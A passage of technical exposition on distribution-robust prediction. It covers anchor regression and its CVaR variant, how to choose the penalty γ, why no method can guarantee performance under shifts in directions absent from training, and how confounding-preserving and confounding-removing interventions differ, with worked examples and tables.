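The shift (3, −2) is only a fifth longer than (3, 0), but it needs five times the γ. No training environment lowered the second covariate, and the only one that raised it also raised the first. The shift (3, 0.5) needs a smaller γ than (3, 0) because it raises both covariates, as that environment did.

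OLS, at γ = 1, does not cover two of the three shifts in the training data. In general, the γ needed to cover a training environment, averaged over all of them including the unshifted one, equals the number of dimensions that the shifts span. That average is 2 here, and it would be 20 if the shifts spanned 20 dimensions.

The required γ also depends somewhat on the choice of origin. If the analyst centres the data on the pooled mean instead of the reference mean, (3, 0) needs a γ of 8.3 and (3, −2) needs 35.

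γ also determines the effect of sampling error. If the shifts are known and the mean residual in each of the four environments has an independent sampling error of size s, a least-squares line through these means has a standard error of s√(γ/4) at a shift that needs γ. That is 1.34s at (3, 0) and 3s at (3, −2). Shifts in a direction that training barely covered need a large γ, so the fitted line is also least precise there.

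### Choosing γ in practice

An analyst with a particular shift in mind can compute the γ it needs. Otherwise, the analyst has to choose γ based on how much future environments are likely to vary. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, if the anchor, covariates and response are jointly Gaussian, the anchor loss equals the 95th percentile of the error across values of the anchor at γ = 3.84, and the 90th percentile at γ = 2.71. Both values of γ come from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and they apply only if future shifts come from the same distribution as past ones. For data that are not Gaussian, they recommend cross-validation that holds out whole environments and picks the γ with the lowest error at the chosen percentile.

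They tested this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The covariates were temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed, and they treated each day as an environment. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block in turn. For the 90th percentile of the daily error, the best γ was about 2, which reduced that error by 10 percent compared with OLS. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35. More protection helped on the unusual days and slightly hurt on the easy ones, as the theorem predicts. The 10 percent figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the γ that did best on the test blocks.

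In intensive care data, Londschien and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in the hospitals that least resembled the training hospitals. They also built a version with boosted decision trees, for which no comparable theorem exists.

Small environments limit the protection that a large γ can give. Sampling noise inflates the estimated squared mean residuals, as it does the estimated shifts, so the penalty partly measures ordinary scatter, which the first part of the loss already counts. Londschien points out that when environments are of equal size, this caps the effective γ at the number of observations in each. With 20 cells per environment, a nominal γ of 36 acts like one of about 13, and no setting gives the protection that (3, −2) requires. Environment size also matters in a finite-sample bound by Rothenhäusler and colleagues for Gaussian noise and many covariates, where the excess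 worst-case error of their sparse estimator shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest environment, however much data the others contain.

### Rare shifts and CVaR anchor regression

In Londschien's example, common shifts are (±1, 0) and rare shifts are (0, ±3). Ordinary anchor regression needs a γ of 10 to cover the rare shifts. Its robustness set is a disc because the mean squared shift is the same in both directions. A disc that reaches (0, 3) also contains (3, 0), which is three times the largest shift that occurred in that direction. Protecting against this larger shift reduces the predictor's accuracy.

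CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of the data:

Σ wₑσₑ² + γ CVaR_α(μₑ²)

At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. For smaller α, Londschien proves an exact guarantee of the same kind, but with a different robustness set. An adversary may reweight the training environments, raising the weight of each by a factor of at most 1/α. Each reweighting gives an ellipsoid, and the robustness set is the union of these ellipsoids.

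If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, this union is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives (the smallest convex shape that contains them), scaled by √γ. At γ = 1 it already contains every training shift, however rare. In the example, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 give a rhombus with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3), which reaches exactly as far as the training shifts in each direction.

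We can use the example's equations to calculate how much the change of shape helps. Both covariates share hidden causes with the response but do not affect it. The response noise has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones.

| Method | Error, common environments | Error, rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
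| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

Ordinary anchor regression has its lowest error in the rare environments at γ = 5, and the CVaR version still does better in both columns. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest total error of any environment, gives almost the same results as OLS. The common environments have more noise, so their total error is already high, and increasing it to reduce error in the rare environments would tend to raise the maximum that group DRO minimizes. CVaR anchor regression avoids this problem by applying the tail average only to the mean residuals.

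In the example with four environments, the convex hull is a parallelogram with corners at ±(2, 0) and ±(1, 1). Covering (3, 0) now takes a γ of 2.25, and covering (3, −2) takes 20.25. These values are lower than 7.2 and 36, but they multiply a larger penalty, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost. The span is unchanged because every point of the hull is a combination of training shifts, so a shift of the third covariate remains outside at every α and γ.

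When the training shifts are elliptical, as Gaussian shifts are, the tail average is a constant multiple of the ordinary average, so lowering α has the same effect as raising γ. At α = 0.1 with Gaussian shifts, the multiple is about 4.4. The CVaR version has no advantage in this case, and its estimates can be more variable because they depend on fewer observations. Sampling error alone can also put small or noisy environments in the worst fraction. In Londschien's three simulated examples, a lower α reduced the typical test error once the training sample had at least 1,000 observations. With smaller samples, it could increase the error in one of the examples.

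### The taxi experiment

Londschien also tested the method on yellow taxi trips in New York. The response is the logarithm of the total amount paid, and the covariates include distance, duration, passenger count, hour, weekday and payment type. Each of 261 pickup zones is an environment. The training data are 6,033,360 trips from July 2019, and the test data are 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

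The experiment compared values of α from 1 down to 0.1, each with a range of γ from 1 upwards. It measured each fit by the mean error across all zones and the mean error in the worst tenth of zones, weighting zones by their trips. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth while the mean error across all zones stayed about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. Among fits with similar mean error, those with a lower α also had lower errors throughout the worst fifth of zones.

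This is decent evidence that the shape of the robustness set matters in real data, where a few zones differ greatly from the rest. It is weaker evidence about how to choose α and γ, because the comparison matches fits by their mean error in April 2020, which nobody could have known in July 2019. It also does not test the theorem directly. The theorem does not extend to trees or neural networks, and even the linear model includes the squares of log distance and log duration. A shift that adds a constant to log distance does not add a constant to its square, so the shifts in this model are not purely additive.

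## Why no method can cover a direction that training never showed

Anchor regression and DRIG offer guarantees for shifts stronger than those seen in training, but only along directions in the training span S. No method can guarantee performance under shifts in other directions without an added assumption, because many models fit the same training data but imply different responses to such shifts.

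### Two covariates, one of which never shifts

Suppose biologists want to predict the activity Y of one gene from the activities X1 and X2 of genes 1 and 2. All of their training experiments shift gene 1, and none shifts gene 2. In the notation of the linear model, X1 = A + η1 and X2 = η2. The ordinary variations η1 and η2 and a noise term ζ are independent with mean zero, and η2 has variance 1. With unlimited data, the biologists find that every training environment satisfies

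Y = X1 + X2 + ζ

What will happen to Y in an experiment that shifts gene 2?

One possibility is that gene 2 activates the response gene, so that raising X2 by one unit raises Y by one unit. But perhaps an unmeasured regulator activates both genes, and gene 2 has no effect of its own. X2 then predicts Y just as well in training, but an experiment on gene 2 leaves Y where it was. Mixtures of the two are possible as well. For every number α, the model with causal coefficients (1, α) and the residual

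ξ = (1 − α)η2 + ζ

produces the same training data. We can verify this line by line.

1. The model's equation for the response is Y = X1 + αX2 + ξ. Inserting the residual gives Y = X1 + αX2 + (1 − α)η2 + ζ.
2. No training environment shifts gene 2, so η2 equals X2 in all of them, and Y = X1 + αX2 + (1 − α)X2 + ζ.
3. The terms with α cancel, which leaves Y = X1 + X2 + ζ.
4. The model also satisfies the conditions of the linear model. The residual contains only η2 and ζ, so it has mean zero, its relation to η is the same in every environment, and the shift A is independent of both.

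Given the same values of A, η1, η2 and ζ, the models produce identical measurements for every cell, whatever their values of α, so no statistic of the training data can tell them apart. The covariance between η2 and ξ is 1 − α, so each model combines a causal effect of α with hidden confounding of 1 − α. The training data determine only the sum of the two, which is 1.

### Shifting the second covariate

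Now let a test environment shift X2 by t and leave X1 alone. Step 2 no longer works, because X2 is now η2 + t. The response becomes X1 + η2 + αt + ζ. A predictor with weight 1 on X1 and weight b on X2 predicts X1 + bη2 + bt, so it misses by

(1 − b)η2 + (α − b)t + ζ

and its expected squared error is

(1 − b)² + (α − b)²t² + Var ζ

For any b and any nonzero t, the middle term grows without limit as α moves away from b. Since every α fits the training data, the worst-case error is infinite for every b. Changing the weight on X1 only adds error, because X1 has mean zero in this environment and is independent of everything else in the formula.

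The table gives the expected squared error minus Var ζ for a shift of t = 10.

| Weight b on X2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 901 |
| 1/2 | 225.25 | 25.25 | 25.25 | 625.25 |
| 1 (the training fit) | 400 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,604 | 904 | 404 | 4 |
| Best b for someone who knows α | 3.96 | 0.99 | 0 | 3.96 |

The difficulty remains even without extreme values of α. Suppose the biologists rule out every value except 0 and 1. The best b is then 1/2, which makes the two possible errors equal, and the excess over Var ζ is 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. Someone who knew α would have an excess of at most 0.99, so almost all of this excess comes from not knowing which of two ordinary biological explanations is true.

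A more flexible predictor hardly improves on this. In the test environment, the covariates have the same distribution under both models, but at any given X1 and X2 the expected response is 10 units higher under α = 1 than under α = 0. A prediction halfway between these expected responses is off by 5 under each model, and any other prediction is off by more than 5 under one of them. So no function of the covariates, linear or not, has a worst-case excess below 25. The predictor X1 + X2 − 5 reaches exactly 25, but only someone who expects a shift of 10 would choose it.

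It is tempting to leave gene 2 out of the predictor altogether. Setting b to zero does keep the prediction still when gene 2 shifts. But Y itself moves by αt, and the expected squared error is 1 + α²t² + Var ζ, which is as unbounded as before. Dropping a covariate protects against its shifts when it is a mere marker of the response, with α = 0. If it influences the response, the predictor misses a real change. (A limit on the size of α would make this error finite.)

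### The general result

The construction works for any number of covariates. Take any vector δ perpendicular to S, and add it to the causal coefficients. To compensate, subtract δ·η from the residual. The new model's response is

(β* + δ)·X + ξ − δ·η = β*·X + ξ + δ·A

because X = A + η. The training shifts have a mean square of zero along every direction perpendicular to S, so δ·A is zero in every training environment. What remains is β*·X + ξ, the original response. In the two-gene example, S is the direction (1, 0), and δ is any multiple of (0, 1).

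Proposition 1 of Kostin and colleagues states that the observationally equivalent models are exactly those with

- causal coefficients β* + δ,
- the same covariance matrix Σ of η,
- covariances c − Σδ between η and the residual, and
- residual variance σ² − 2δ·c + δ·Σδ,

where δ ranges over all vectors perpendicular to S. If the analyst has ruled out some parameter values beforehand, the set contains only the models that remain.

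The construction shows that all these models fit, and the following argument shows that no others do. The subtraction used earlier to recover coefficients from variance shifts gives (Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ)β* for every environment e, and a rival vector of causal coefficients must give the same result. Each matrix Σₑ + μₑμₑᵀ must therefore map the difference between the rival and β* to zero, which happens only if the difference is perpendicular to S. The data thus determine β^S, the part of β* that lies in S, and leave the rest unconstrained.

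Kostin and colleagues count two models as equivalent when their means, variances and covariances match in every training environment, because expected squared error depends only on these. The models constructed above also match in their full distributions, so skewness and other finer features of the training data cannot distinguish them unless the analyst adds an assumption about those features.

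Identifying β* along S may not identify any single coefficient. In the earlier case where every training shift was a multiple of (1, 1), suppose that the shift (1, 1) raises the mean response by 5. Then the two coefficients add up to 5, but they could be (5, 0), (2, 3) or (−95, 100). The new shift (2, 0) would then raise the mean response by 10, raise it by 4, or lower it by 190, respectively.

In general, two equivalent models whose coefficients differ by δ predict the same effect of a new shift v exactly when δ·v = 0. All equivalent models predict the same effect only if v lies in S. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) addresses the corresponding question for a wider class of models. In that class, models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on an unseen one exactly when the relations that link them under the observed conditions also hold under the new one.

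### Why the robust predictor survives inside the span

If β* is not identified, how can anchor regression give an exact guarantee? Write the causal coefficients of a candidate model as β^S + δ, and the robustness set as before, with M = γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ, where the columns of R are the new directions. The robust risk of a predictor with weights β is then the sum of three terms:

- its error in the reference environment,
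- γ(β^S − β)·M_seen(β^S − β), and
- γ′ times the squared length of Rᵀ(δ − β).

The first term is the same for every candidate because all of them share the reference distribution. The second contains only β^S, which the training data determine. Only the third term contains the unknown δ. When all test shifts lie in S, γ′ is zero and the third term vanishes, so every candidate gives the same robust risk and the same best predictor. When γ′ is positive, the third term has no upper limit, whatever β is.

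The two-gene example shows how little causal knowledge the first case requires. If a new experiment shifts gene 1 by any amount, the response is still X1 + X2 + ζ under every α, so the predictor X1 + X2 has an error of Var ζ, the lowest possible. This predictor gives gene 2 its full weight even though nobody knows whether gene 2 affects the response, because X2 still predicts Y reliably as long as nothing shifts X2.

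If the test shifts can move X2 with a mean square of up to t², the minimax weight on X2 becomes (1 + αt²)/(1 + t²). At t = 10 this is close to α, which can be any number. If the training shifts instead span every direction, only the zero vector is perpendicular to S, so the data identify β* completely and the guarantee extends to shifts in any direction.

### Why the choice of method makes no difference

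A training procedure turns training data into a predictor. The models with α = 0 and α = 1 produce the same training data, so the procedure returns the same predictor for both. For t = 10, that predictor has an excess error of at least 25 under one of the two models. The argument assumes nothing else about the procedure, so it applies to any method, including future ones.

Econometricians have long known this principle. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) divided inference into two steps, first from the observations to their distribution and then from that distribution to the structural equations that produced it. A larger sample improves only the first step.

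Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, treat an estimator as a function that takes a distribution and returns an answer. If two models share a distribution but give a quantity different values, the function would have to return two answers for the same input. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the identifiability of observation-driven models* (2019) states that without identifiability, no estimator of the quantity is consistent, meaning that none is sure to approach the true value as the data accumulate.

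Several common remedies look as though they might help, and each fails for a slightly different reason.

A larger model can fit more complicated relations, but the relation in the example is already simple. With enough data, a neural network learns X1 + X2, which is the best prediction in training under every α. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) reports that even arbitrarily expressive neural networks cannot, in general, recover the effects of interventions from purely observational data. The biologists' data are experimental for gene 1 but purely observational for gene 2.

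Cross-validation does not help either, even if it leaves out a whole environment at a time. The environment left out also shifts only gene 1, so the weight b = 1 attains the lowest possible error, Var ζ, in every round and under every α. Attaining the lowest possible error in every training environment therefore gives no information about α. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, validation on data like the training data is not a reliable way to choose a model for use elsewhere.

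Randomizing increases the expected error here. If the procedure chooses between b = 0 and b = 1 with a fair coin, its expected excess error at t = 10 is 50.5 under either model, twice the 25.25 from the fixed weight 1/2. Because the error is squared, averaging the two weights does better than choosing randomly between them.

Unlabelled covariates from the test environment don't help either. They reveal t, but the lower limit of 25 holds even if the person building the predictor knows that t is 10.

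Some methods identify a causal function from data with little variety by adding assumptions. The method of Yang and colleagues reweights a single dataset to create artificial environments, and it assumes that the noise is independent of the causal prediction. In the two-gene example, the covariance between the causal prediction X1 + αX2 and the residual is α(1 − α), so this assumption rules out every value of α except 0 and 1. Those two values are the two candidates that gave an error of 25.25. To choose between them, the method needs an additional orthogonality condition, which Yang and colleagues say is not testable in general. Their goodness-of-fit test checks invariance, and a wrong candidate can pass it.

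The same kind of proof works for nonlinear models. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) constructs two models with two binary treatments and a binary outcome. In the first model the outcome requires both treatments, and in the second it requires only the second treatment. In both models, the second treatment never occurs without the first unless someone intervenes. The outcome also requires a background condition that always produces the first treatment unless someone intervenes. The models therefore give the same observational data and the same results in every experiment that sets only one treatment. They differ when an experimenter withholds the first treatment and imposes the second. The outcome then has probability 0 in the first model and p² in the second, where p is the probability of each background factor. In a linear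 model, however, separate experiments on two covariates would determine their joint effect, because the individual effects add.

An experiment in the new direction does help. If the biologists raise X2 by 2, the mean response rises by 2α, so they can determine α by measuring enough cells. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) turns this into a procedure. It keeps a list of all the models that fit the data so far, chooses an intervention for which they predict different outcomes, and removes those whose predictions were wrong. It stops when the remaining models predict the same outcome for every permitted intervention within a chosen radius. The resulting certificate is valid if the true model was on the initial list, which is an assumption.

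### What the result does not claim

A method may still generalize to a direction absent from training, but the result shows that this cannot be guaranteed. As in the one-covariate example, the training fit may happen to be the causal one. Here that happens if α is 1, and the fit then has no excess error under any shift of either gene. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that good results in new environments can be accidental in this way.

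Agreement among trained models is no reassurance either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that a training pipeline can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Someone who retrains a model several times may notice such differences and take them as a warning. The two-gene example gives no such warning, because training has a single best predictor and every run finds it. Averaging over many runs therefore does not reduce the uncertainty about what gene 2 does.

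The proof also requires that the analyst cannot rule out hidden confounding, though confounding need not be present. In every model except the one with α = 1, η2 and the residual have a nonzero covariance of 1 − α, so an analyst who could rule out confounding would know that α = 1. The same holds in general, because c − Σδ can be zero for only one δ when Σ is invertible.

The proof also does not cover a direction that training showed, even weakly. Suppose one training environment had shifted gene 2 by 0.01. The mean response there would rise by 0.01α, so unlimited data would identify α and the infinite worst case would disappear. The boundary between directions inside and outside S is this sharp only with unlimited data. With finite samples, the error in a weakly shown direction can still be large. Suppose that Var ζ = 1, that the environment has 10,000 cells, and that the biologists know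 the size of the shift exactly. The average of Y − X1 − X2 then has a standard error of 0.01, so the estimate of α has a standard error of 1. At t = 10, the predicted response has a standard error of 10, and reducing it to 1 takes a million cells. Maclaren and Nicholson warn more generally that a quantity can be identifiable and still be impossible to estimate in practice, because tiny errors in the distribution cause large errors in the answer.

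### The objection that nature is not an adversary

A practitioner may object that the worst case over such a set is too pessimistic to matter, since nobody picks α to make a predictor fail and a coefficient of a million is absurd.

Part of the answer is that the worst case here is taken over every model that the evidence has not excluded, and involves no adversary. The two models that gave the error of 25.25 are both ordinary. In one, gene 2 activates another gene, and in the other, something unmeasured activates both genes. Biologists run knockdown experiments largely because they cannot tell such cases apart by watching undisturbed cells.

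The objection is still right that some values of α are more plausible than others, and a Bayesian can express this as a prior distribution. Suppose the biologists' prior for α, given everything the training distributions determine, is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At t = 10, the best weight is b = 1, and its expected excess error is 100 × 0.25 = 25. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be 1. These numbers are finite and useful, but they come from the prior, and a million more cells from the same experiments would not change them.

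Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general rule. If the data depend only on the identified part of a model, then seeing the data does not change the distribution of the unidentified part given the identified part. His main example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 52 positive tests, 699 negative tests and 36 missing results. Depending on the missing results, the share of positives in the sample could be from 6.6 to 11.2 percent. Testing more people would not narrow this range if the same fraction of results went missing.

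Data can still influence beliefs about α indirectly. The biologists know that the causal effect and the confounding add up to 1. If they also believe that confounding is usually weak, an α near 1 becomes more plausible. That inference may be sensible, but it depends on their belief about confounding, which they cannot check with the training data.

How much such a belief helps depends on whether it is right. Gustafson considered an analyst who gives a probability of one half to the assumption that results are missing at random, which would identify the HIV rate. In large samples, this prior reduced the root mean squared error by 16 percent, compared with not using the assumption, when averaged over cases where the assumption held half the time. It raised the error by 12 percent when averaged over cases where the assumption never held. A moderate prior is therefore a reasonable choice in his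 example, because the loss is modest if the assumption is wrong. That loss has a natural limit, since an HIV rate must lie between 0 and 1. The loss from a new shift direction has no such limit, because αt can be any size.

Another way to avoid the worst case is to assume that environments are random draws from one population. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) starts from the premise that generalizing to arbitrary environments is impossible and aims instead for a predictor that does well with high probability over environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many training environments are needed under this kind of sampling. Suppose the biologists have 20 environments, drawn independently from the same population as the future ones, and none of them shifts gene 2. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer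 than 14 percent of all environments shift it. With 60 such environments, the bound falls to 5 percent.

That is a guarantee about how often a new direction will appear, but it doesn't limit the error when one does. It also no longer holds if the laboratory starts suppressing gene 2 next month.

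## What else the guarantee assumes: how a change acts and the shape of the relation

Anchor regression and DRIG both assume that a shift adds a term, independent of the noise, to the variables, and that the relations between the variables are linear. If either assumption fails, the error in a new environment can exceed the guaranteed bound, even if the shift lies entirely inside the training span S.

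Christiansen and colleagues provide a framework in which one can relax each assumption separately. Their model is

X = g(A) + η

Y = f(X) + ξ

A is the anchor, the function g gives its effect on the covariates, and f is the causal function, which replaces β*·X. The noise terms η and ξ may both depend on a hidden variable H, but they are independent of A and have mean zero. Because the model only has to reproduce the training and test distributions, it can include some covariates that respond to Y, with their dependence on Y rewritten as dependence on H.

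An intervention replaces the equation for X or the equation for A and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For a set of interventions and a model N, let R_N(h) be the largest expected squared error of the predictor h, and let R*_N be the lowest value of R_N that any allowed predictor achieves. The stricter standard introduced earlier, that the training distribution admits generalization to the set, then requires for every ε > 0 one predictor h with

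R_N(h) ≤ R*_N + ε for every model N that gives the same training distribution.

This holds whenever these models also agree on the test distributions, as they do in the two-gene example when only gene 1 shifts. Christiansen and colleagues give the following sufficient conditions for cases where the models might disagree. The training range is the set of covariate values that can occur in training.

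| The change acts on | Covariates stay in the training range | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| X (well-behaved) | yes | the training data identify f on the training range |
| X (well-behaved) | no | the same, and the values of f on that range fix it everywhere |
| A | yes | the training data identify f on the training range, and g at the old and new anchor values |
| A | no | all of the above |

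"Well-behaved" restricts how a change may involve the hidden variable.

### A change that follows the hidden variable

Suppose that X is the dose of a drug, Y is a health outcome, and H is the severity of the illness, which doctors can judge but the dataset does not record. In training, the dose depends on the hospital's policy A, on chance, and on severity. A new protocol then sets the dose in exact proportion to severity. Christiansen and colleagues prove that no predictor generalizes to such a change. In their model,

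H = σε_H

X = κA + ε_X + H/σ

Y = βX + ε_Y + H/σ

The noise terms are independent with mean zero, and in this example they and A each have variance 1. The positive number σ is the scale of the hidden variable.

1. In training, H/σ equals ε_H. The equations reduce to X = κA + ε_X + ε_H and Y = βX + ε_Y + ε_H, so σ leaves no trace in the data.
2. The new protocol sets X = iH for a known positive number i. This means X = iσε_H, or equivalently ε_H = X/(σi).
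3. Inserting this into the equation for the response gives Y = (β + 1/(σi))X + ε_Y.

Under the new protocol, one more unit of dose comes with 1/i more units of severity, and each unit of severity changes the outcome directly by 1/σ. The best coefficient is therefore β + 1/(σi). It depends on 1/σ, which cannot be estimated from the training data because nobody measured severity.

A predictor with weight b has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − (b − β)σi)². OLS on the training data gives a weight of 1.33 when β, κ and i all equal 1.

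| Scale σ | Best weight | Error of the best weight | Error of the causal weight, 1 | Error of OLS, 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 6.44 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 2 | 1,046.44 |

The policy A shifts the only covariate, so S contains every direction. The training data also identify β, because A is an instrument. Generalization still fails because the new dose depends on the hidden variable in a way the training doses did not.

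The causal weight has a guarantee because its error is 2 at every σ. The error of any other weight increases without bound as σ grows. But 2 is twice the error of the best weight, so the causal weight fails the stricter standard.

### Changes that remove or preserve confounding

Christiansen and colleagues define two kinds of change that don't cause this problem. A confounding-removing intervention makes the covariates independent of the hidden variable. Assigning doses by lottery or giving every patient the same dose does this. A confounding-preserving intervention computes the new covariates from the anchor, g(A), the original η and independent noise, so the hidden variable still enters only through η. Examples include additive shifts and a protocol that moves every dose halfway to the average.

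A set of interventions is well-behaved if all of them preserve the confounding or at least one removes it. The protocol X = iH does neither, because it uses H itself instead of η, which is a mixture of H and chance.

The proof also gives a practical method for confounding-preserving changes, assuming the training data identify f and the new covariates stay in the training range.

1. Estimate g(A) as the average of X at each value of the anchor, and subtract it from X to recover η for every unit in the training data.
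2. Subtract f(X) from Y to recover ξ.
3. Apply the planned change to the recovered values of A and η to obtain the new covariates X′.
4. Compute the new responses f(X′) + ξ, and fit a predictor to the simulated data.

In the one-covariate example from *Anchor regression*, η is H + ε_X and ξ is 2H + ε_Y. Halving every deviation in the reference environment, where X = η, gives X′ = η/2. The best weight rises from 2 to 3, because a one-unit deviation in X′ corresponds to a two-unit deviation in η. The weight 3 has an error of 3, compared with 3.5 for the old weight of 2 and 5 for the causal weight.

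The theorems for anchor regression and DRIG do not cover this change, because it is not an additive shift. With f identified, the analyst can still compute the change's consequences, but must know what it does to X and must be right that it does not act on H directly.

### When causal coefficients are the safe choice

For any change to X or A, the expected squared error of a predictor h is

E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + Var ξ + 2E[ξ(f(X) − h(X))]

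The causal function makes the first and last terms zero, so its error is Var ξ under every such change. Under a confounding-removing change, ξ is independent of X and has mean zero, so the last term is zero for every predictor and no predictor can have an error below Var ξ. The causal function is therefore a minimax choice if the set contains even one confounding-removing change, whatever else it contains.

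Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is also the only minimax solution if the predictors are linear and the set contains changes that raise the mean square of X above any limit in every direction at once. The proof uses the formula above to show that any predictor whose worst error is no larger than that of the causal function can differ from it by a mean square of at most 4 Var ξ in any environment. A linear function with different coefficients would exceed that limit once X moved far enough.

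The words "in every direction" matter because strong shifts in only some directions may not make the causal weights optimal. The abstract of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' published article gives a looser rule, that causal parameters are optimal when interventions affect many variables, or affect only some but strongly. But suppose that in the two-gene example, gene 2 has no causal effect and only gene 1 shifts. The causal weights are then 1 and 0, and their error exceeds that of the training fit by 1 however strong the shift is, because they ignore gene 2, which carries information that no change in the set can disturb.

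*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies which information of this kind is safe to keep. In its setting, someone publishes a predictor, and the people subject to it then change some of their covariates. An insurer's customer might install safety features in a car, which lowers the risk of a claim, or choose a different colour, which changes only the prediction. The customer can change certain known covariates but cannot act on the response directly.

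Predicting the response Y from its direct causes is stable here, but Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from a larger set, the stable blanket, does at least as well in every environment. The stable blanket contains the direct causes of Y, the covariates that respond to Y and that no intervention affects, and the other direct causes of those covariates.

For example, let Y = X1 + ξ and X3 = Y + ν, where ξ and ν are independent with variance 1. Predicting Y from X1 alone gives an error of 1. The best predictor from both covariates, X1 + (X3 − X1)/2, has an error of 0.5. Shifting X3 by t raises that error to 0.5 + t²/4, so including X3 helps only if the shift stays below about 1.41.

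However, leaving out everything downstream of a manipulable variable can be too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, Y is a fair coin toss and a sensor reports it. Someone can manipulate a switch that makes the sensor wrong 10 percent of the time. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of one half and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A predictor that gives the sensor's reading a probability of 90 percent has an error of at most 0.09, whatever happens to the switch. The stable blanket is optimal in the worst case only under further conditions, which require interventions strong enough to destroy the information in the variables it leaves out.

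Kühne and colleagues also tested these ideas on a physical device, a tunnel with a controllable light source and several light sensors. The task was to predict a binary outcome derived from one sensor. An adversary could choose among up to 49 environments that altered two other sensors, and it chose the one that most lowered the average prediction. The predictor that used all the variables did worst when the adversary had many environments to choose from. A method that searched three training environments for stable subsets selected the light settings and two sensors that the adversary could not alter. It tied for the lowest error with a predictor given the same variables in advance, except when the adversary had the fewest environments to choose from.

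The predictor based on the light settings alone, the choice implied by the device's published causal graph, had a higher error. The data also contradicted several independences that the graph implied, probably because background light reached all the sensors. One device is limited evidence, but it shows that a mistaken causal graph can lead an analyst to discard useful covariates.

### Planning for the wrong changes

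A predictor tuned to a limited set of changes can do better than the causal function, and its worst error is no higher as long as the actual changes belong to that set. Christiansen and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear when the changes fall outside the set. Their proof uses shifts stronger than those in the set, but a different kind of change can also remove the advantage, without making any covariate value unusual.

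In the one-covariate example, X has variance 3 in training. If an experimenter assigns X at random from its training distribution, the confounding disappears, and a weight b has an error of 5 + 3(1 − b)², where 5 is the variance of ξ and 1 is the causal weight.

| Fit | Weight | Error in training | Error when X is randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.67 | 3.67 | 6.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 5.24 |
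| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 guaranteed an error of at most 4.43 for shifts of up to √5. Under randomization its error is 5.24, although the covariate's distribution has not changed. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only additive shifts and randomization is not one. But an analyst who monitored only the covariates would see no sign that the guarantee no longer applied.

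This is a reason to prefer the causal function when little is known about future changes, even though its error is higher in ordinary conditions. The protection requires knowing f and covers only changes to the covariates or the anchor.

### When the hidden variable itself shifts

Suppose a new strain of a disease increases severity in every patient, and severity affects both the covariates and the outcome. The causal coefficients of the covariates remain correct, but the part of the outcome that they do not explain has shifted.

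We can add such a change to the one-covariate example, where Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. The training environments shift only X. In the new environment, H rises by 3, which also raises X by 3. For comparison, the table includes an environment in which an intervention raises X by 3 and leaves H unchanged.

| Fit | Weight | Error when X rises by 3 directly | Error when H rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
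| OLS | 1.67 | 7.22 | 19.22 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.76 | 30.47 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.00 | 41.00 |

The weights closest to the causal coefficient do best or nearly best in the column where X moves by itself, and worst in the column where H moves. When X moves by itself, Y rises only as much as X does, so a low weight is right. When H moves, Y rises three times as much as X, so a low weight predicts too small a change.

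X has the same distribution in both new environments, normal with mean 3 and variance 2, and both covariate shifts lie within S. But the two shifts have different directions in the space of all the variables. Training included pushes to X and none to H. So checking that the covariate shift lies within S is enough only if the change does not also act on hidden variables or on the response.

A few measured responses would show which explanation is right, because the mean of Y is 3 if X moved directly and 9 if H moved. With 20 patients, the standard error of that mean is about 0.74, so the two explanations are easy to tell apart.

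Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue against relying on causal effects for prediction with an example in which the direct causal effect of X is 1 and the test environments shift only the hidden variable H. At every strength of the shift, the causal weight does worse than OLS, anchor regression with γ = 5 and the fit with γ = 0. Anchor regression is slightly worse than the other two for small shifts and better for medium and large ones. The theorem for anchor regression covers such a change only if the training environments contained shifts of the same origin.

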